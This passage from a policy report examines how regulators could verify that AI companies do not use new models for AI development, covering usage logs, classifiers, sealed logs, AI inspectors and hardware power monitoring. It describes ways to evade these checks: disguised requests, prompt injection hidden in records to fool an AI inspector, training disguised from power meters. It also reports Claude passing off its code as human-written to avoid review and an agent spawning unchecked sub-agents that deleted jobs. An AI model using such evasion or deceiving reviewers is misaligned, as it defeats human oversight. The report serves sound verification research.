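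This rule comes closest of the export rules described here to an end-use restriction on AI development, because the same training run can be lawful or unlawful depending on what the model is for. However, it concerns weapons and intelligence work, and does not forbid training a model merely because it would be better than the last one. The supplier also has to learn the purpose from its customer, since it normally cannot see what the chips compute after delivery.

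The United States has repeatedly changed its conditions for selling chips to China. BIS restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, but the government later allowed sales again. In January 2026 BIS said it would consider licences case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's more powerful H200. The buyer would need procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States would have to test the chips' performance. These conditions help to establish what the buyer receives and who may use it, but they are much less useful for finding out what models the users train.

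Enforcement has likewise concentrated on where chips go. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that American authorities put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. Shipping records and server locations can help prove such a case, but they would be little help if the approved buyer kept the servers and trained a forbidden model on them.

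### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The public lost access to them, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank. Access returned on 1 July.

The action restricted access to the models rather than particular uses of them, so members of the public lost access whether they wanted the models for medical research or for hacking. American export law generally does not govern what a company does with its own technology inside the United States, unless the company gives a foreign national access, so Anthropic's American researchers could presumably have kept using the models for AI development. In this respect the action was almost the opposite of Amodei's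 waiting period, which would restrict use but not access.

Compliance was also much easier to check than it would be under a waiting period. Any customer could see whether the models were available, but people outside Anthropic could not as easily see whether a researcher had used one to plan a training run.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects that the administration built its system for controlling AI releases in near-total secrecy. It wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies challenge restrictions in court. These protections would matter at least as much if the government could restrict a company's research, because officials could use that power to favour a rival.

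### When supplier and user are the same company

Most steps in export control have a possible equivalent for an AI company's own model:

| Export control | Equivalent during a waiting period | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Licence with conditions | A regulator approves the uses of the new model | Permitted and forbidden work can look alike |
| End-use statement | Each team signs for its access and states its purpose | The company collects promises from its own staff |
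| Knowledge rule | Staff who run the model must refuse work they know is AI development | They work for the company that would benefit |
| Visit after shipment | An inspector arrives at short notice and examines jobs | Seeing the model reveals little about its use |
| Refusal of the next sale | A regulator blocks the next model or imposes a fine | The company still has the current model |

A sale leaves records with both the buyer and the seller, so if a factory claims that it bought ten machines and the supplier's invoices list twelve, an inspector knows that something is wrong. When an AI researcher uses her employer's new model, no other company needs to record it. Internal forms could create a similar trail, but the employer would control both sides of it and could falsify them. If the employer rents its processors from a cloud provider, the provider might have some independent records.

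An exporter may have commercial reasons to overlook a violation, as the IBM case suggests, but the government can fine it or refuse its next licence if a customer breaks the rules. An AI company's infrastructure team has less reason to challenge the research team, because both benefit if the next model arrives sooner. A law could change this by making particular managers personally liable for false statements.

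Refusing the next sale works best when the buyer has no other source. India showed interest in a Japanese supercomputer when its talks with the United States stalled. By 1991, the American and Japanese governments had agreed to consult each other before each sale to a country of concern. Martin and Raghuram report that India's nuclear and defence researchers built their own supercomputers because they could not use the Cray for their work. An AI company needs a supplier even less, because it has already built the restricted model.

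A regulator would still have some leverage, because it could block the release of the company's next model, as Amodei proposes, or stop the company from buying more chips. Either penalty might hurt the company more than losing one imported computer hurts a weather service. But the regulator would have to discover the breach first, and by then the company might already have used the model to improve its successor.

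A regulator could also offer established AI companies lighter checks and rely on their records, but it should secure its right of entry first. BIS had a similar programme for pre-approved buyers in China, who could receive certain goods without post-shipment checks if they agreed to records reviews and possible visits. eWeek reported GAO's finding that the Commerce Department had reached no agreement with China on the visits. In September 2025, BIS announced that it was revoking such approvals in China.

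### Controls on employees

Export law applies even within a single company when foreign employees are involved. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export, and the company may need a licence.

Companies often manage this risk with a technology control plan. The plan specifies what material is controlled, who may see it, and how the company will keep others from accessing it, for example with locked rooms and separate computer accounts. Employees receive training and may have to sign that they understand the rules. An AI company could write a similar plan for a new model and withhold access from everyone who works on capabilities.

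A technology control plan mainly governs who has access to a technology and does much less to control how they use it. An engineer with access to a model could query it for a colleague who lacks access. The plan also depends on a clear line between employees who may have access and those who may not. An inspector can check nationality from a passport, but a line between capabilities and safety researchers is less reliable because a company can reassign someone in an afternoon.

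In 1985, American officials considered whether to restrict who could use supercomputers in the United States or to monitor users' work. According to State Department papers, there were 109 American-made supercomputers worldwide, excluding the Defense Department's, and 65 of them were in the United States. Scientists from communist countries had received hundreds of hours of computing time there. Officials could ban these scientists from the machines, with or without exceptions, or let the managers of computer centres screen each scientist's programs.

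Screening would have let harmless research continue. But officials expected it to require a complicated bureaucracy, carry a greater risk of misuse than a ban, and give the managers an enforcement job they would not want. They chose a ban as their opening proposal for talks with universities. The officials' papers also recorded apparent agreement that scientists were unlikely to risk military work if they had reason to think someone was monitoring them. Monitoring can therefore be useful even if it misses some violations, as long as users do not know which ones.

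The same trade-off applies to a waiting period, because shutting out the whole research department would also stop safety work. The list of permitted accounts suggested earlier would be a reasonable compromise if the company finalized it before the model was ready and moved nobody between safety and capabilities work until the wait ended. The list would have to cover AI agents too, since an agent running on an older model could otherwise send the new model a research question without any person logging in.

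## What usage records can show

Usage records (stored prompts, outputs, tool calls, code changes and job logs) are good evidence of purpose because people usually have to tell a model what they want. The company's systems can also record the request and the answer when an agent running on an older model sends a research question to the restricted one. Companies already keep many of these records to fix faults and catch misuse. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, lists separate monitoring of its coding agent, pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting approval) and security.

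### What each record reveals

Suppose the researcher who spent a day on a new scoring rule for reinforcement learning had used a restricted model. Her first prompt would describe the idea. The model's tool calls, the commands it issues to edit files and start programs, would show eight jobs sent to the research cluster. The experiment logs would list each run's settings and results. An inspector with all three records would recognise AI development at once, but in harder cases might have only one or two of them.

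| Record | What it reveals about purpose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Often the aim, in the user's own words | The aim of a question stripped of its context |
| Outputs | What the model produced, such as a training script or a proof | Where the output went next |
| Tool calls | Which systems the model worked on | Work that someone copied across by hand |
| Code changes | Which software changed, when, and who approved it | Which model wrote the code, and whom shared code was meant to serve |
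| Experiment logs | What a training run tested and whether it worked | Whether the idea came from the restricted model |
| Access rights | Who could use the model, and with which tools | What they used it for |

The material around a prompt can reveal more than the prompt itself. Anthropic's automated checks on customers' requests cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A similar check would probably catch a researcher who attached her training script to a mathematics question, but it would reveal nothing about her purpose if she pasted in only the inequality she wanted proved.

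Code changes are plentiful but hard to attribute to a particular model. Fudan University, summarising Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's internal repositories as of May 2026, and that engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Nearly every change to the training software may therefore involve some model, and during a waiting period the inspector has to know which one. A label supplied by the model or its user may be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a case where Claude tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. It would be safer for the software that runs the model to stamp every output with the model's version.

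### What companies could disclose

An inspector might start with a company's own summary of its records. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list questions that companies should answer about the models they use internally. Several bear on purpose:

- which kinds of task the models do, such as coding, AI research or generating training data
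- whether they usually work unsupervised for seconds, minutes, hours or days
- what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviews
- what share of the company's internal inference runs on its internal models
- which uses the company prohibits, and roughly how many employees have access

Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by what it is used for, so a model that helps with AI research counts even if customers can also use it. A waiting period needs an equally broad definition, because Anthropic may sell a new model from the first day of the wait. Under the narrower definition used elsewhere, the model would stop counting as internally deployed on the day it went on sale.

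They would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. A quarterly report could arrive long after a 14-day wait had ended. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company internally deploys a substantially more capable model. This would at least put a description of the model's planned use on file when the wait began.

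Even an honest summary may be too coarse to reveal a breach. A company could truthfully report that staff used a new model mostly for coding and testing while one team used it to redesign the training method. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders cannot easily verify such reports without access to the models and the systems around them. They expect companies to have weak incentives to mislead, since a false statement would remain on record. That argument is less reassuring under an end-use restriction, because a company could gain a lead over its competitors by lying.

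### Scher's catalogue

The widest survey of possible checks covered here is the catalogue that Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in June 2026. Scher describes 28 mechanisms for verifying an international halt to certain AI research, and sorts them into four groups by target:

- **Covert projects** (eight mechanisms), including whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and search warrants
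- **Declared organisations** (twelve), including code review, resident auditors and recordkeeping at companies known to be capable of the research
- **Declared chips** (five), including checks on what known data centres train and run
- **Non-proliferation** (three), which would keep models capable of AI research, and the methods for building them, from spreading

He notes that five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. He also had in mind a ban on the research itself, whichever model does it, which is stricter than a waiting period. An inspector using his methods during a waiting period would therefore also need the version stamp described above.

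Four of the mechanisms depend on reading records. One is to run a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on all of a model's inputs and outputs to flag sessions that look like forbidden research. Scher warns that users could disguise their requests, much as they now get around other safeguards, and that the classifier would cover only the chips it was installed on.

AI-assisted code review, the screening mentioned earlier, would cover experiment logs and research documents as well as code. Scher ranks it first in its group, in rough order of priority. Programmers already use AI reviewers to find bugs, and he thinks some of these tools could be adapted to look for violations.

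Companies could also register research plans in advance, as drug companies register clinical trials. This would mainly prevent accidental breaches. But if inspectors found a forbidden project that nobody had registered, the company also could not use an honest disagreement about the rules as an excuse, because it had already broken the duty to register. For a 14-day waiting period, each team could file its planned uses of the new model before training ended, and a regulator could settle doubtful cases before the period began. The plans would be hard to judge, though, because nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to.

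Recordkeeping with disclosure on request is the least demanding method for a company. The company would keep meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs, and hand over the ones inspectors asked for. Scher expects companies to accept this more readily than they would accept resident auditors, but considers the evidence weaker and ranks the method tenth of the twelve methods. The evidence would be stronger if inspectors picked jobs at random from a complete list, because the company could not then prepare only its most innocent files.

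To monitor a declared company, Scher favours automated methods such as code review and inference monitoring. Many AI companies already run classifiers on their models' inputs and outputs, so adding AI development to the list of forbidden uses would be a "small difficulty". But he sees a "large difficulty" in proving to outside inspectors that the classifiers covered everything.

### The ban on building competing models

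Anthropic took the easier of those two steps in the same month. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and with the release of Fable 5 on 9 June it added safeguards to enforce part of that ban automatically.

At first, users could not see Fable 5's safeguards at work. If the safeguards detected a request about building frontier language models, they would weaken the answer by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, according to a passage from the original system card that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that a backlash from researchers and developers began within hours. Anthropic relented the next day, and flagged requests now go openly to a weaker model or are refused with a reason.

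*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for originally hiding the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard until they find a wording that gets through, so making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. This also matters for inspections, because a classifier that checked a company's own researchers would probably be built by their colleagues, which would make it about as visible as a safeguard can be.

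The public evidence on accuracy is thin. Anthropic estimated that the original safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of customer organisations. This estimate covers how often the safeguards would act, but not how many of the affected requests concerned frontier development or how many such requests the safeguards would miss. By September 2026, false-alarm rates for this classifier were among the lowest of Anthropic's safeguards, but the company's help page gives no figure. Broad filters can make obvious mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model just after the launch, though Fable 5 soon answered it normally.

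Sorting sessions accurately enough for statistics is easier than sorting them accurately enough to accuse a particular team. OpenAI could show how its researchers' use of coding agents had shifted towards monitoring runs, because a few misplaced sessions hardly change a percentage. But an inspector who relies on one misplaced session could accuse a team wrongly.

The existing classifier also covers much less work than a waiting period would. It flags work such as building pretraining software, connecting many processors for training, or designing AI chips, and Anthropic expects the vast majority of AI research to be unaffected. The classifier might well allow the scoring rule for reinforcement learning, so Anthropic could not enforce its own 14-day promise simply by applying the same classifier to its staff.

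Much of the enforcement against outsiders concerns distillation by competitors. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's analysis of that document, Anthropic considers an attack successful if someone gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a model trained on them improves at high-risk work such as coding or hacking. Anthropic summarises some of the reasoning that customers see to make the answers less useful for training. When it tested these defences by training models on its own transcripts, the gains in coding and hacking were clearly smaller, but results in biology were mixed. These defences don't require knowing why a customer asked a question, and they offer little protection against the company itself, which has the full answers.

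A company that polices its customers wants its classifier to work, because every violation it misses may help a competitor. IFP even recommends that several federal agencies help companies resist distillation. During a waiting period, however, each missed violation would help the company running the classifier, which would also choose how suspicious a session must look before anyone reviewed it. An inspector could reduce this conflict of interest by setting that threshold herself. She could also have someone submit requests that clearly broke the rule, without warning the company, and count how many the classifier caught.

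### False alarms

Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose staff and agents hold one million sessions a day with a restricted model, and 500 of those sessions are forbidden. The classifier catches 90% of the forbidden sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones. It makes 450 correct flags and 9,995 false ones, so only about 4% of its flags are right. The table shows this case and three others, all based on made-up numbers.

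| Assumptions, for one million sessions | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 forbidden; 1% of permitted sessions flagged | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 500 forbidden; 0.1% of permitted sessions flagged | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 500 forbidden; 100,000 sessions of safety research, of which 20% are flagged; 1% of the rest flagged | 450 | 28,995 | 1.5% |
| 300,000 forbidden; 1% of permitted sessions flagged | 270,000 | 7,000 | 97% |

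If each flag took ten minutes to check, the first case would require about 218 people working eight hours a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about 30. For comparison, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's internal monitors pass about 50 cases a week to researchers for manual review.

The assumed rate of 500 forbidden sessions in a million is close to the 0.03% of customer traffic that Anthropic expected its safeguards to affect. AI development makes up a much larger share of usage inside an AI company, because it is the company's main business. Staff may keep using older models for this work during the wait, so a classifier that ignored the version stamp would send the inspector large amounts of lawful research to review. On the restricted model, much of the permitted work would be safety testing and alignment research, which resemble the forbidden work far more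 than a customer's tax question does. The third row shows the effect of mistakenly flagging a fifth of that research.

However, the last row shows that a company could not easily ignore the rule altogether. If nearly a third of all sessions were forbidden, almost every flag would be correct, and an inspector could establish the breach by reading a few dozen flagged sessions. Classifiers are therefore much better at revealing widespread forbidden use of a model than at finding one small team that breaks the rule.

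Inspectors would catch small teams more easily if they looked at patterns across sessions. In the first case, suppose that the million sessions come from 5,000 accounts with 200 each. An innocent account would receive about two false flags a day. If ten researchers held all 500 forbidden sessions, each of their accounts would receive about 47 flags and stand out. Anthropic has found the same approach useful against outsiders. It caught several attacks through stolen customer accounts only by comparing many requests over time, and it is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days partly for that reason. Inspectors checking a waiting period would need the records for considerably longer.

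A team could evade the comparison by spreading its 500 sessions over 500 accounts, but it would have to involve many more people or agents. The comparison would also flag safety researchers' accounts every day. Still, an inspector can ask a few dozen teams to explain their usage, whereas she cannot ask about 10,000 sessions one by one.

### Missing records

All these calculations assume that the inspector has the records of every session. Completeness, meaning that the inspector has been shown all the records that exist, is much harder to establish than the content of any one record.

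Anthropic's internal monitoring shows that a company's coverage can fall far short even when it wants to find problems. The monitors described in its August risk report look for misbehaving models, so they do not test for AI development. One reads all output that models produce with extended reasoning in common agent software. Another checks 25% of the consequential tool calls made by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools and about 0.02% of everything else. If sampling were random, a secret project of 500 sessions would have a 63% chance of at least one session being checked at the 0.2% rate, and about 10% at the 0.02% rate. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off.

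According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record. A forbidden research session would not normally leave such an obvious sign. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

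In a second failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million exchanges between Claude and contractors who rate its answers ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so an inspector who looked only at that log would have seen no sign of a problem. Anthropic was still able to run a newer classifier over the transcripts it had retained. The classifier flagged 62 transcripts, not counting deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse. An inspector should therefore insist on seeing the original sessions as well as the company's log of flagged exchanges.

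Searches can also miss existing records. While investigating cases in which its models had reached the internet during security tests, Anthropic had an agent search its transcripts. The agent missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Staff found the set in August while collecting material requested by METR, an outside evaluator, and Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. METR's request helped only because staff noticed the gap and disclosed it.

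Outside reviewers usually have to work with what a company selects. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a confidential document with some results of its internal monitoring for signs of faster AI research. METR could assess those results, but could not tell from them what Anthropic had left out. Anthropic was cooperating, whereas a company that meant to hide a project could run it on a copy of the model with no logging.

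### Sealed logs and independent meters

A sealed log would make records harder to alter after the fact. For each session, the company's software would compute a hash, or short fingerprint, from the session's contents and the previous session's fingerprint. Changing or removing one entry would alter every fingerprint after it. If the company sent its latest fingerprint to the inspector every hour, it could not change earlier entries without being caught. The fingerprints would reveal no trade secrets, because nobody can reconstruct a research conversation from one.

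Scher mentions a version of this idea, a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code kept for later audit. The mathematics is old and reliable, so a company could start sealing its ordinary logs soon. It is harder to prove that every session enters the log. If the software never recorded a session, the log's fingerprints will still match, and sealing the log does not correct a false project name entered in it.

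An independent meter could reveal some of the unrecorded sessions. Suppose the sealed log accounts for eight million processor-hours of inference during the wait, but a device outside the company's control measures ten million. The company would have to explain the other two million, even if the meter couldn't show what the processors were doing. But a 5% error in the meter or in the estimate of each session's processor time could hide up to half a million processor-hours, enough for a great many research questions.

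This method is less mature than sealing logs. Scher expects that checks on chip use will need significant research before governments can rely on them. For now, a regulator could make a rough comparison with cloud providers' records and customers' bills.

### AI inspectors

A regulator could extend Scher's idea of confidential code screening to all of a company's records. An AI inspector would read them inside the company and send out only a verdict, such as that the restricted model wrote code that a training run used on the sixth day of the wait.

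Anthropic has tried something similar on itself. Before publishing its assessment of Mythos 5's behaviour, it gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, a near-final draft and access to many of the internal Slack channels where staff had discussed the findings. It asked the model whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important, and requested a short opinion for publication. The model wrote that the draft was a fair summary and that commercial sensitivity had limited the detail in a few places.

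The experiment shows that a model can read a large body of confidential discussion and produce a short public judgement. It provides much weaker evidence that the judgement was right, since readers cannot check it against the discussion. Anthropic also chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided what it could read. When staff did not tell the model to avoid its own reviews of earlier assessments, it found them and wrote something very similar.

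A company that wanted to cheat could hide instructions to the inspector in its records, such as a sentence in a code file telling any AI reviewer to report no violations. Models have become much better at resisting this technique, called prompt injection. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker succeeded in only 0.45% of its attempts on Mythos 5 without extra safeguards, but with 200 attempts per scenario it succeeded at least once in 8 of the 40 scenarios. A company that knew which model the inspector would use could practise against it privately for months.

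A regulator could therefore choose the AI inspector's model and instructions, and test the inspector on records containing planted violations. It would also need to run the inspector on computers that the company could not alter, and give it the sealed log, so that the company could not substitute edited records. Each of these steps seems feasible, but Anthropic's review included none of them, and AI inspectors remain the least proven of the methods for checking secret records.

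A verdict alone would also be hard to enforce. If the AI inspector reported a violation and the company denied it, a court would want to see the evidence. Scher envisions automated reviews that pass cases to people only when necessary, so a regulator would need a few experts with permission to read the disputed records. In a domestic system, these experts could be government employees bound by secrecy. Between the United States and China, each side would have to let experts from the other country or a third one examine the research it most wanted to protect.

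## What computing hardware can show

Running a model uses chips and electricity even if the company leaves the session out of its logs. Inspectors could therefore check a company's account of its computing against evidence from the hardware. They could measure power or network traffic to tell training from inference, re-run a sample of the company's computations, use chips that attest to the software they run, or account for all the chip-hours at a site.

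These techniques can help establish which model ran, how much computing it did, and whether that computing was training or inference. They reveal much less about what the computing was for. An agent writing code for a training run and one building a customer's website can run on the same new model and use the same amount of power and time, so an inspector would have to read their text to tell them apart.

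*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that inspectors must confirm both that a company's declared computing is what the company says it is and that no large undeclared computing exists. The paper deliberately covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but a breach of a waiting period could be far smaller.

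### Telling training from inference

Workload classification means inferring what kind of computation a chip is running from signals such as power draw. It works because training and inference make different demands on a chip. In each training step, the model processes some examples, and the software calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error and then updates the parameters. During inference, the model only processes inputs. Memory speed limits the parameter update, so the chip briefly draws less power, and a sensor can detect the dip.

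In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran one of 17 language models or did one of 25 other jobs. Their classifier sorted recordings of models that were not in its training data into training, inference and non-AI work.

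Nvidia chips also report their temperature, power draw and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari classified workloads using nine such readings, taken once a second. This method needs no extra equipment, but the AI company could falsify the readings because its own software collects them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that some tamper-proof mechanism prevents this.

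A single power meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program, tested on simulated data, that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down.

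These methods are designed to detect training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the electrical signature of permitted work on one H200 and flagged anything that differed from it. An inspector using this method does not have to anticipate every way of disguising prohibited work.

| Method | Tested on | Result without disguise | Result with disguise |
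|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one chip's power cables | One H200, 17 language models | 97% of recordings sorted correctly | At least 99% of training caught for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth |
| The chip's own readings | Nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% sorted correctly | 95% on average for most unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% for the hardest |
| Meter for a whole site | Simulated data | At least 96% of training caught in five minutes | As little as 27% caught in five minutes; at least 87% within a day |
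| Comparison with recorded signatures | One H200, one small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours, mostly while idle | All 188 hidden episodes caught, typically within three seconds |

The disguise that worked best against the power probe mixed a little training into a lot of ordinary inference and updated only a small set of added parameters. When Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the power dip, detection rose to at least 98%. All four of their disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

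The disguise that worked best against the site meter varied the amount of work in each training step. In a small experiment, this nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result. A company might also flatten its power use with batteries, which some sites may install anyway to protect the grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the batteries and the chips.

A company could also sabotage the signature method at the start by secretly training a model while the inspector records the permitted work. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so an inspector would have noticed nothing wrong. To guard against this, inspectors would have to supervise the recording and later run some disguised training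 to check that the monitor still worked.

Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from inference would not reveal a breach of a waiting period, because the company would still be allowed to train models with help from older ones. The classifier would be more useful for enforcing a pause on training, such as the one the AI Futures Project suggests, in which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to distinguish as their computations converge. Reinforcement learning already includes a lot of inference, because the model has to generate practice attempts.

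Network traffic is another signal. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates, and a device on the cables between them could copy this data and compare it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think such devices could be fitted to existing chips, but they list designing the devices and analyzing the data as unsolved problems.

### Re-running a sample of declared work

An inspector can check which model produced a piece of text by running the model again. This is difficult because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Software picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them.

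Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, deal with the randomness by having the company record the seed, a number that fixes the random choices. The inspector then:

1. picks a past session at random and obtains its prompt, output and seed
2. feeds the whole text into a trusted copy of the model, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it
3. works out which token the trusted copy would have chosen at each point
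4. measures how far the recorded tokens depart from those choices, and compares the average with that of honest runs

More than 98% of tokens match when the company is honest. The researchers tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using two types of Nvidia chip. It could almost perfectly detect a cheaper, heavily compressed version of a model from 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and with one model the smallest changes were hard to detect when the inspector's chips differed from the company's. Adjusting how randomly the compressed model chose its words fooled a simpler test but not this method. The researchers did not test substituting an entirely different model, which should usually be easier to detect.

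*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the rounding differences are usually predictable too. Cankaya's program, running on an ordinary processor, reproduced every bit of the calculations that a small language model made on several types of Nvidia chip. The program requires details of the hardware and software, and the number of requests the chip processed together. Most of this stays fixed, so the company only has to record one extra number at each step. The main exception was some software for compressed models, which adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

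Checking for an exact match could also expose hidden work. Chips usually process several requests at once, and a company could add an unreported one. The extra request may change the rounding of the others, so the inspector's result would no longer match. This does not always happen. Cankaya found that the number of requests made no difference when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

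During a waiting period, re-running would be most useful for checking the version stamp on research records. If a training script carries an older model's stamp but the older model would not have written it, the inspector has good reason to suspect that the new model did. She would need a fairly large sample. Checking 3,000 research sessions would give her a 95% chance of including at least one with a false stamp if one session in a thousand had one, but only a 3% chance if one in 100,000 did.

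The company could get around this check by asking the new model for an idea and then telling the older model to write the code. The re-run would match because the older model did write the code. Re-running also shows only that a model produced a particular text, and the same model may have produced other texts that the company never recorded.

The inspector also needs a copy of the model, which is one of the company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides could physically secure. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, might avoid the problem, but the method is still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 44 minutes to prove that a model with seven billion parameters had computed a single token correctly.

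### Chips that attest to their software

Some chips can produce a signed report of what software they started with. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this works on Nvidia's chips. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip. A checking program obtains a chain of certificates linking that key to Nvidia, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates. The program then obtains the chip's report and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the report came from a genuine Nvidia chip and that nobody has altered it.

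The chip's report describes the chip's own configuration. A second report, from the main processor, contains a measurement of the software loaded at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that this arrangement now extends to systems with several chips and encrypts the data passing between them. Establishing which model ran would also require the measured software to compute a fingerprint of the parameters it loaded and include it in a signed report.

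Companies use these features to keep data safe from whoever operates the computer, so the encryption hides the prompts and answers, which are the best evidence of purpose. However, attestation could make records of them more trustworthy. If the approved software will run the new model only with a sealed log switched on, a valid attestation report would show that the logging program was loaded when the session began. This would be partial evidence that the log is complete, though only for chips that produce such reports.

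The inspector also has to trust the chip. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting to the properties of large AI models, assumes that the company may control the rest of the machine but that the processor and the Nvidia chip work as described. An American regulator might accept that assumption more readily than a Chinese regulator would. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach and say that countries may have to replace insecure chips.

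### Accounting for every chip-hour

Attestation and re-running cover only the work an inspector knows about. To find the rest, she could compare the declared work with a measured total for the whole site, as with the independent meter described earlier.

Small measurement errors can hide a lot of computing at a large site. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and the inspector can measure their total use to within 1%. The equivalent of 1,000 chips could then go unaccounted for. Over a 14-day waiting period, those chips could do 336,000 chip-hours of work without the discrepancy exceeding the margin of error.

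A power meter alone is far less accurate. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a meter could miss on an Nvidia A100. Meters miss work because the energy a chip uses per operation varies. In their measurements, it varied about 25-fold, mostly with the format in which the chip stored numbers. Even with the format known, it still varied twofold, mainly because of the numbers themselves.

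A cheating company could do its declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy saved on something else. The meter would show a total that honest work could also have produced. The energy limit on hidden work is:

*hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in energy for overheads) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation*

Overheads include the power a chip uses when idle. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

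In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. Uncertainty about the energy used by that work could hide operations equal to about 90% of capacity, and uncertainty about overheads could hide another 26%. The total, 116%, can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a number format that runs twice as fast as the declared one.

That figure is an upper limit that perhaps no single cheating strategy can reach. But in a practical test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run. Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use would lower the limit to 34%, but only if the inspector also knew the chip's clock speed, and no method of learning the clock speed is ready for use. Several further assumptions, including that the hidden work resembles one of two types of language-model calculation,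 lowered the limit to 5.9%.

If that best case applied to a whole site, 5,900 of its 100,000 chips would remain unexplained. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that their result for one chip holds for many. Achieving the 1% error in the example would therefore probably also require other evidence, such as attested logs or network data.

### Small experiments and large tests

An unexplained 1,000 chips would be more than enough for much AI research. The earlier estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100 chips comes from a 2025 study by Barnett. Scher gives the equivalent as roughly 10^21 operations in total. Eight chips are 0.008% of the illustrative site, so the inspector's measurements would have to be 125 times as accurate to reveal them. If the 1,000 unexplained chips were H100s, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second,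 they could complete 10^21 operations in about 40 minutes.

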